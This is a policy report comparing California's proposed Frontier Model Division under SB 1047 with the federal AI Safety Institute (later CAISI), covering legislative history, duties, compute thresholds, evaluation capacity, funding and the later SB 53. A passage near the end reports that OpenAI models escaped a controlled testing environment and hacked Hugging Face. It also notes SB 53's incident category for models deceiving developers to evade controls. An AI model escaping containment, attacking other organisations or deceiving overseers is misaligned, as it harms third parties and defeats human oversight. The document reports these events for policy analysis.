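# California's proposed Frontier Model Division and the technical capacity of the US AI Safety Institute

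## The two bodies and their history

In 2024, California and the federal government were both trying to settle who should check the most powerful AI models, and how. A California state senator's bill, SB 1047, proposed a new office called the Frontier Model Division. The US Department of Commerce was building up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. California legislators removed the Division from SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September. AISI opened and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

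Comparing the two helps show whether a government body could do this work at all. Such a body would need a clearly defined job and the technical capacity to do it, meaning staff, money, access to models, testing skill and computing power.

### Frontier models and covered models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments gave the term a semi-official definition in the declaration on AI safety they signed at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reproduces the passage, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrower systems with harmful abilities. Under this kind of definition, a model can stop counting as a frontier model without changing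 at all, because a competitor has released a better one.

That is awkward for a law, since a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. SB 1047 therefore defined the models it regulated, called covered models, by the inputs to their training instead of by their abilities. In the version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also qualified if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

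Under the bill's definition, a large computing cluster had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the main threshold. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

The bill covered a model only if it met both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, so falling prices could have left some very large models exempt. For example, a model that used 10^26 operations costing $60 million would not have been covered. As a partial remedy, the bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to reset the computing thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and changed only with inflation. If the agency missed its first deadline,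 the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

Computing power and cost are only proxies for danger, and the bill's supporters knew that they were legislating ahead of the technology. *SB 1047* (2024), the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

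The danger itself had a separate legal name, critical harm, and the final bill listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
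- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The dollar figure did not apply to the weapons category, where only mass casualties counted. A harm also did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model was part of a larger piece of software and did not contribute materially to the harm. A tester who found that a chatbot would explain how a pathogen spreads would therefore also have to show that the model added something a library or search engine would not.

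### Evaluating, reviewing and auditing

Evaluating a model means running it on tasks to measure what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. Araujo and colleagues define safety evaluations in much the same way, as tests across tasks that reveal a system's behavior and capabilities on risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. People often use the same word for two other activities that require much less of whoever performs them.

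Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone break into a power company. An evaluator sets up a practice network, gives the model a human attacker's tools, and records how far it gets. A document reviewer reads the developer's report of such a test and checks whether the results support its conclusions. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules and the law, including whether staff ran the promised test before release and whether the responsible executive actually had the authority to stop the launch.

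The reviewer and the auditor can do their jobs well and still miss a dangerous model. If the practice network was too hard, or the staff gave up after ten attempts, an accurate report of the test will look reassuring and a compliance audit will find nothing wrong. Someone has to test the model again under different conditions to detect the danger. Evaluation also has limits, since a model that fails a task today might succeed with better tools or more attempts, but only evaluation produces new evidence about the model.

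The final text of SB 1047 divided oversight among developers, private auditors and state officials. Developers would have had to assess their own models before putting them to use and record the tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent private auditor every year to report on their compliance and internal controls. State officials would mostly have reviewed documents. The Attorney General would have received a redacted copy of each developer's safety and security protocol, the written plan setting out its tests, safeguards and shutdown conditions, and could have requested the full version.

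### The Frontier Model Division

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from that month, places the new Division inside the state's Department of Technology. This was an odd placement, because the department's existing job was to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects. In an early text of the bill (the California Legislature's *SB 1047*), the Division's duties included reviewing developers' annual certifications and publishing summaries of its findings.

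The arrangement met almost no resistance for months. Plural Policy, a service that tracks state legislation, lists three Senate committee votes of 9 to 0, 11 to 0 and 5 to 0. The full Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Division was still in the Department of Technology after five rounds of Senate amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

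In June, legislators in the Assembly moved the Division to GovOps and put it under the direct supervision of a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Department of Technology is itself part of GovOps, but the move took the Division out of a department with other priorities and placed it under a board explicitly independent of that department. The governor would have appointed three of the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one each.

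The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 8 to 0 on 18 June, though its analysis listed the Board's structure and responsibilities among the matters that still needed more detail. Two weeks later the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1. The next version of the bill, dated 3 July, still contained the Division.

The Division lasted about six more weeks. On 15 August, as the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted amendments that removed it. He said enforcement had always run through the Attorney General, so the state would lose little by doing without a new regulator. But the amendments also redirected developers' filings, including their reports of safety incidents, from a specialist office to the Attorney General, and gave the job of writing regulations to GovOps, a general administrative agency.

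The Board remained and grew to nine members, with five appointed by the governor and two each by the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. Some seats were reserved for particular kinds of expert. GovOps would write the rules, and the Board would have to approve them before they took effect. The governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the Board. The Board was due to take this form on 1 January 2026.

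Dropping the Division did not make the bill more popular, although nobody can know how the votes would have gone if it had stayed. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that day, gives the vote as 49 to 15, but the official count is 48 to 16. Assembly members can change their votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same, which could account for the difference. The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

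The bill that went to the governor did not include the Frontier Model Division, which had been removed about six weeks before the veto. Accounts that say Newsom vetoed the Division are therefore wrong. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) names only the Board of Frontier Models. Newsom objected chiefly to regulating models by their size and cost, and he cited the federal AISI as one of the bodies already developing better-grounded guidance. The legislature did not override the veto.

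### The federal institute

The AISI was a few months older than the bill. The United States and the United Kingdom both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. The British institute (called UK AISI in this report) grew out of a government taskforce on advanced models that dated from that April. In the United States, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving NIST tasks that included guidelines for testing AI systems, and the Commerce Department set up the American institute within NIST to carry out that work. Congress passed no law creating it, so the next administration could reshape it by executive action.

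Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's first director in February 2024. On 8 February the department announced a consortium of outside organizations to work with the institute. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the introduction of Wiener's bill to the same day, one day later than the legislative record. The law firm also describes the bill as relying on standards that the AISI would develop, and that reliance remained in every later draft. The final text required California's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent, at a minimum, with whatever the AISI and NIST had issued.

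By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues had grouped the American, British and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a specific remit for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The AISI had begun to publish by then, starting with a strategic vision in May 2024 and a plan for international work on AI standards in July.

President Trump revoked the founding order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), has a combative tone. Lutnick complains of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

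The center's tasks changed less than the rhetoric suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would pay much more attention to foreign systems, including possible backdoors in models from adversary countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interprets the change as a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluation continuing. Slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee that month confirm that the center stays within the agency. It therefore makes sense to treat the AISI and CAISI as one institution that changed its name and emphasis.

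The table below sets the two histories side by side, which makes them look more alike than they are. The California column lists the drafts, votes and veto in the history of a proposed office that never opened. The federal column describes an office that operated long enough for its shortcomings to show.

| Date | California's proposed body | Federal institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | — | The US government announces the AISI, inside NIST |
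| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 on 7 February, with the Division in the Department of Technology | The AISI gets its first director; Commerce announces the consortium on 8 February |
| May 2024 | The Senate passes the bill 32–1 on 21 May, with the Division still in the Department of Technology | The AISI publishes its strategic vision |
| June 2024 | Assembly amendments put the Division in GovOps under a five-member Board | — |
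| July 2024 | The 3 July text keeps the Division | NIST publishes its plan for global engagement on AI standards |
| 15 August 2024 | Amendments remove the Division; a nine-member Board remains and GovOps gets the rule-writing | — |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the bill 48–16 and the Senate agrees 30–9 | — |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill | Newsom's veto message cites the AISI's work on guidance |
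| 20 January 2025 | — | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; the AISI remains |
| 3 June 2025 | — | Lutnick announces the AISI's conversion into CAISI, still inside NIST |

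## What each body was asked to do

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) last included the Frontier Model Division in its 3 July 2024 version. That version gives the Division twelve numbered duties, none of which requires it to run a model. The AISI's job that year included running models, but it could not compel developers to cooperate.

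### The Division's duties in the July text

The Division's main job would have been to review developers' certifications of compliance each year and publish a summary of its findings. Every developer of a covered model would have had to submit one annually, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification would have had to state the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the results of the developer's own assessment, and the testing the signing officer had relied on.

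Under the California bill, developers would have had to give the Frontier Model Division their safety and security protocol before training began. Their first certification would have been due up to 30 days after release, so the public could have been using a model for a month before the state learned the results of its safety tests. The Division could not have blocked a release. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the Attorney General would have had to sue to enforce that ban.

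In such a lawsuit, the Division was to advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It also had to draft model jury instructions, which the Judicial Council (the policymaking body for California's courts) could adopt or ignore. The draft had to cover the rigor of a developer's protocol, how to compare it with those of similar companies, and how well the developer had investigated its model's hazardous capabilities.

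Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours, and the Division had to publish the reports in anonymized form. Few companies can spend $100 million on a training run, so readers might still have been able to identify the company with its name removed.

The Division would have issued guidance, standards and best practices for preventing critical harms, along with guidance on auditing developers, and reviewed its guidance every 24 months. Developers would only have had to "consider" this material, but the Division would have set the computing thresholds by binding regulation.

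In the July bill, legislators deleted the Division's duty to accredit third-party auditors and added a duty to issue audit guidance under the same paragraph letter. Developers would now file their latest audit report instead of a certificate from an accredited auditor. Plain-text copies of the bill can mislead readers because they lack the strikethrough that marks deleted words in the official version, so the accreditation duty still appears to be in force. These copies also run together two versions of the fee clause. The June wording had fees covering the Division's reasonable costs, while the July wording only said that fees could not exceed them.

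In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the Division two new powers, accrediting auditors and adjusting the thresholds. The committee reasoned that an office able to decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it needed supervision, which was the reason for the Board of Frontier Models. By 3 July the Division had lost the accreditation power, half of that reason, but the Board remained.

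In preparation for emergencies, the Division would have had to describe the kinds of AI events that could justify a state of emergency and the actions the governor might then order, and to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one. A second committee would have dealt with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may freely download and modify. Its work included guidelines for evaluating models, the listed duty closest to testing. But the guidelines were for developers of open-source models that could not cause critical harm, and the developers would have run the tests.

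The last of the twelve duties was to publish the bill's dollar amounts each year after adjusting them for inflation.

When the California Legislature removed the Division in August, it eliminated some of these jobs instead of moving them all to GovOps and the Attorney General. The final bill required nobody to review the yearly compliance statements or publish incident reports, and it dropped the emergency guidance and both advisory committees. The state would have lost the only office with a duty to read the filings, although Wiener had said it would lose little.

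### The AISI's job in 2024

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on AI safety. NIST had to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. With the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, it had to help make testing environments available.

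The AISI took on much of this work and added evaluations. In its strategic vision of May 2024, its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination among organizations working on AI safety. That meant doing research, developing new test methods, evaluating particular models and writing guidelines. In July it published draft guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models.

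Most of this work cannot be done by reading documents. Someone designing a test of hacking ability has to try it on several models to learn whether the tasks are too easy, too hard or badly specified. If every model fails a benchmark, the models may be harmless or the benchmark may be broken, and the designers can only find out which by examining the failures.

The AISI could not compel anyone to take part. The executive order included a compulsory reporting rule for developers, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, but the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department assigned the work to a different bureau. The institute had to ask developers for access to new models, which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give in August 2024 but could have refused.

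California nearly made it a legal duty for developers to consider the institute's guidance, which was voluntary everywhere else. The July text required developers to consider guidance from the Division and NIST. The final text replaced the Division in that requirement with the AISI and GovOps.

The table sorts the duties of both bodies by the kind of work each duty would mainly have required. "Legal work" includes routine administration. The sorting is a judgment based on how the duties are worded.

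| Body | Duty | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Review yearly certifications and publish summaries | Expert reading |
| Division | Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Expert reading and legal work |
| Division | Issue guidance on safety and on audits | Expert reading |
| Division | Publish anonymized incident reports | Legal work |
| Division | Describe AI events that could justify a state of emergency | Expert reading and legal work |
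| Division | Appoint and consult the emergency committee | Expert reading |
| Division | Appoint and consult the open-source committee | Expert reading |
| Division | Levy fees | Legal work |
| Division | Draft model jury instructions | Expert reading and legal work |
| Division | Update the computing thresholds | Expert reading and legal work, with test results from someone who has the model |
| Division | Review its guidance every 24 months | Expert reading |
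| Division | Publish inflation-adjusted dollar amounts | Legal work |
| AISI | Write guidelines for developers | Expert reading |
| AISI | Develop test methods and benchmarks | The model itself |
| AISI | Evaluate advanced models | The model itself |
| AISI | Carry out research on AI safety | The model itself, for most experiments |

### Whether the Division needed testers

Under the July text, developers would test frontier models, private auditors would check compliance from 2028, and the Division would read what they sent. The state would not test models itself, which answers the objection that California had no team able to do so.

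That reply addresses the cost of testing better than the skill required. Nine of the Division's twelve duties call for expert reading, mostly of material about tests. Under the July text, each developer would have had to choose, before training began, the tests and results that would be enough to show that a model was reasonably safe, and name them in its protocol. The Division would then have had to judge whether those tests were good enough.

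Suppose that under a testing protocol, a model passes if it fails to break into a practice network in ten attempts. If the model's real chance of success is 5% on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all ten and passes is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The developer would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%. A reviewer could find this flaw with a simple calculation, without using the model.

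Other flaws are much harder to see on paper. The developer's staff might have written poor instructions for the model or left out a tool that a real attacker would use. A small amount of fine-tuning might unlock an ability that the original model seemed to lack. The protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with such later modifications, but a confident description can hide weak testing, and people learn to recognize weak testing mainly by running such tests themselves.

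The Division could have managed without the AISI's computing power or a secure place to run unreleased models, but it would have needed at least a few people who had tested models elsewhere. A developer's protocol had to contain enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, so the Division could in principle have asked someone to check a doubtful result, but nothing in its duties required the developer to give that person access to the model.

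### The threshold as a worked example

The duty to update the computing thresholds every year shows how much the Division could have done through expert reading. It would have had to base each new threshold on the scientific literature and accepted standards, and set it to single out the models most likely to cause critical harm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained why the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations might need to be lowered or raised. By its account, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that amount. Better training data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union had already set its threshold there. Models trained with 10^26 operations might instead prove harmless, and reviewing all of them would then overwhelm the Division when it needed to focus on much larger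 models.

Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence about what models of different sizes can do. Under the July text, the Division had to consider the computing power used to train covered models that had "been identified as being reasonably likely" to cause critical harm, but the text did not specify who would identify them. The Division also had to consider federal thresholds and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community.

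The Division would have received reports only on models above the threshold, because only developers of covered models had to send certifications. If every model trained with 10^26 operations looked harmless, those filings could have supported raising the threshold, although they would have come from the companies that stood to escape regulation. Evidence for lowering the threshold would have had to come from elsewhere, such as academic tests or the AISI.

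The bill's fixed $100 million cost test also made it easier for the Division to narrow the law's coverage than to widen it. If training with 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, a model trained with half as many operations at the same prices would cost $50 million and stay outside the law however low the Division set the computing threshold. As the committee acknowledged, lowering the threshold might have had no effect until the legislature changed the cost test, whereas raising it would always have worked.

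A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that level the original developer remained responsible, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee its model's safety through so much further training. It noted that, according to OpenAI's documentation, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). By comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications that the committee warned might be unreliable.

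The fine-tuning that began to shift the model's behavior used about one 65-millionth as many tokens as the original training. The bill's fine-tuning threshold was 30% of its main threshold. If each token takes about the same computing power in both kinds of training, the bill's threshold, as a share of the original training, was roughly 20 million times higher than the point where behavior starts to shift.

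Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without giving it a new ability to cause mass casualties, and the amount that becomes dangerous could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Narrowing that range requires an experiment that fine-tunes a model by increasing amounts and tests it at each step. The Division could have based a regulation on the results, but it had no duty to run the experiment and no assurance that anyone else would.

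### The jobs California assigned in 2025

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same senator. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that it became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act created no specialist AI regulator. Its text, available in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides oversight among three existing offices and asks none of them to run a model.

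The law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

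The Office of Emergency Services (OES), better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, received the job closest to the Division's. It must run a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and review the reports that developers send. Large developers also send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. From 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report on incidents. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page had a working portal for incident reports and risk summaries by May 2026.

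The first big test of the reporting rule came that summer, when OpenAI models escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why, since three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behavior and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

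SB 1047 would have covered more incidents than SB 53. Its definition of an incident included a covered model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, instead of SB 53's usual 15 days. Lawyers could still have argued over whether the Hugging Face attack increased that risk, but OpenAI would have had a much harder time treating the attack as plainly outside the law. Wiener told Pho that California should have kept the original approach.

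OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law, proposing that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget says OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but that was SB 1047, not SB 53, which dates from January 2025.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework, so enforcement depends on someone noticing the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

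In September 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible violation, which only the Attorney General could take to court. The Attorney General must also publish a yearly anonymized report on whistleblower disclosures, starting in 2027.

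Large developers must keep sending confidential risk summaries to the OES even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become a formality unless the office analyzes what it receives. The foundation generally favors light regulation, but it identifies nearly the same weakness as ARI. The OES needs staff who can judge whether a developer's assessment is sound. It has at least one such recruit in Michael Chen, a co-author of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a long study of how to implement the law, for which Scott Singer was lead writer. The study concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

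The Department of Technology, where Wiener had first placed the Division, was given the job of keeping the definitions current. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Division could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, but the department can only send the legislature a report.

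## Paying for government evaluation

California planned to make AI developers pay for the Frontier Model Division, while federal taxpayers paid for the AISI. In both cases, legislators had to appropriate the money. The AISI and its successor, CAISI, have had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The Division never had a budget, but estimates for two other California oversight schemes suggest it would have cost more than $2 million a year and less than the tens of millions needed for a full regulatory commission.

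### Fees on developers

The July 2024 text required the Division to charge fees, including one for filing the yearly certification of compliance. Total fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of administering the section that set up the Division and its Board. The money would have gone into a special account, the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and been available "only upon appropriation", so the Division could not have spent it until the California Legislature included it in a budget.

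The cap on fees was probably meant to keep SB 1047 a majority-vote bill. Under Proposition 26, a constitutional amendment that California voters passed in 2010, a regulatory charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulation generally counts as a tax, and tax increases need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The cap also limited what the fees could pay for. The Division could have charged developers for the time a specialist spent reading their test results, but it had no duty to run models, so it would have struggled to justify a fee for a testing laboratory. The fees could not have paid for the Attorney General's lawsuits or for CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, because those came under other sections.

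Fines would not have covered the funding gap, because the bill directed only fees into the Programs Fund. For a first violation, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model, or up to $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

When legislators removed the Division in August, they apparently removed the fees too. The official digest of the final bill, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 1047*, mentions neither a fee nor a special fund. GovOps and the enlarged Board would presumably have relied on the General Fund, the state's main fund for tax revenue.

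### Estimates of the cost to California

The appropriations committees of both houses placed SB 1047 on their suspense files, which hold bills with significant costs until the committees can compare them. The bill's record lists two fiscal analyses for the Senate committee, dated 3 and 16 May 2024, and one for the Assembly committee, dated 5 August. A search did not find the texts of these analyses, so the best available guides to the Division's cost are two later estimates of what other bodies would cost.

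The lower estimate, for SB 53, appears in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis *SB 53* (August 2025). The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. This would pay for eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, as well as outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb the cost without new funding.

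At that stage SB 53 gave the Attorney General several jobs similar to the Division's, such as reviewing safety incident reports, publishing an anonymized summary, and updating the definition of covered developers by regulation. The Division had more duties, so it would probably have needed more than eight people, including some with technical skills missing from the department's list. The comparison is inexact because the $2 million also covered investigations and enforcement, which SB 1047 left to the Attorney General.

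The estimate also doesn't match the law that passed. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators in September 2025 directed the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Department of Justice still needed money for its remaining duties. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the department requested $4.3 million, with consultants expected to cost about $250,000 a year. That request combines one-time and continuing costs, so it isn't evidence that the yearly cost had doubled.

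The higher estimate is for a much more powerful body. A proposed ballot initiative would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven members, an executive director and its own staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reviewed the proposal in a January 2026 letter that the state's director of finance also signed. The LAO (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, including hiring and keeping technical experts.

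The commission would certify companies each year, conduct investigations and audits, and issue emergency orders. In limited circumstances, it could also delay an increase in a system's capabilities. The Division would have had none of those powers, so it should have cost well under that amount. But the estimate is rough. The LAO warned that costs would depend on how many companies the commission regulated and how it used its authority.

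### Splitting a $5 million bill

SB 53's $2 million for eight positions works out to $250,000 per position, including consultants' fees. At that rate, a Division costing $5 million a year could have paid for 20 people. If five developers had split the cost equally, each would have paid $1 million a year, less than 1% of the computing cost of one covered model, which had to exceed $100 million.

The size of the fee would have depended on how many developers paid it. Two developers would have paid $2.5 million each, and ten $500,000 each. The Division's costs would not have fallen in proportion to the number of developers, because it would have had to write the same guidance and threshold regulations for two as for ten.

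The Division might have had no developers to charge for certifications in its first year. It would have needed staff well before 1 January 2027, the deadline for its first threshold regulation. If developers had been slow to train covered models, the Division would have needed General Fund money to start work.

Under the ballot initiative, if registration fees do not raise enough to establish the commission, the state controller can advance it up to $10 million from the General Fund. The commission must repay the money with interest within three years of the first annual assessments. Those assessments can reach 0.5% of a company's California revenue, so a company with $1 billion in California revenue could owe up to $5 million, enough to fund the whole office in the example above.

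Charging by revenue is easier on small companies than splitting the cost equally. It also raises more money as the industry grows, whether or not the regulator's workload does. SB 1047's cap would have stopped the Division from keeping any resulting surplus.

California chose neither approach for the oversight it enacted. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations lists the Department of Justice's SB 53 costs under the General Fund, so taxpayers pay for the review and enforcement work. The committee also lists the $2.5 million that GovOps expected to spend on planning CalCompute under the General Fund.

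### How NIST found the AISI's first $10 million

The AISI started with money that Congress had already given NIST. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of June 2024 slides from the agency's Program Coordination Office, NIST would reprogram up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, moving it from other uses within its existing budget. That fiscal year began in October 2023 and ended the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

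Congress cut NIST's research programs from $890 million in 2023 to $857 million in 2024, so the agency had less research money to move around. If the AISI received the full $10 million, NIST's other research programs had about $43 million less than in 2023, a fall of nearly 5%.

This cut is easy to miss in the budget totals because the account that pays for NIST's research grew from $953 million to $1.08 billion. That account also includes community projects, money that legislators direct to particular recipients and that NIST only passes on. Funding for those projects grew from $62.5 million to almost $223 million, which more than offset the cut to the laboratories.

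According to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024), director Laurie Locascio told the House Science Committee in May that NIST had already responded to the cut by freezing hiring, reducing its number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaling back some programs. The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised the agency's AI work but worried that these added responsibilities could distract it from its core programs. NIST also had more than $1 billion of overdue maintenance on its buildings.

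For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration asked Congress for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST. Only part of this was for the AISI, because the request also covered testing infrastructure, technical guidance and other work under the 2023 executive order. Still, adding even half of the money to the AISI's original $10 million would have more than tripled its funding.

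Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution for that year instead of a normal budget. This kept most accounts at their 2024 levels, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* records. The institute's funding stayed at $10 million.

### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for CAISI

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused and gave the agency $1.847 billion in total, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

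In the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending bill, Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science and allowed "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. The $10 million maximum was about 0.5% of NIST's total budget.

In April 2026, House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work for the following year. Their letter, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), treats CAISI's $10 million as part of the $55 million. If that is right, at least $45 million went to other AI work at NIST. Some of that work may have helped CAISI indirectly, such as research on how to measure AI systems.

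By July 2026 the center had received $10 million for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress had kept funding the center through a change of president, a change of name and a proposed cut to its parent agency, but it had not raised the amount, so inflation slowly reduced what the budget could buy.

### Proposals for 2027

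Congress sets federal spending in two steps, and proposals for CAISI's future involve both. An authorization creates or continues a program and sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, which can be much less than the authorized amount.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363, a bill that would authorize CAISI in law for the first time (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would allow $20 million a year, twice the current amount.

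Obernolte himself thinks that is too little. During the committee's debate, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. At a hearing the next month, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, that CAISI would actually need closer to $100 million a year. He cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as evidence of how urgent the center's work had become.

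Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, without naming a figure. He mainly wanted them for recruitment, since people who can test advanced models can easily earn more at private companies. Support for a better-funded center from a Trump official and members of both parties was some progress, but they had not yet provided the money.

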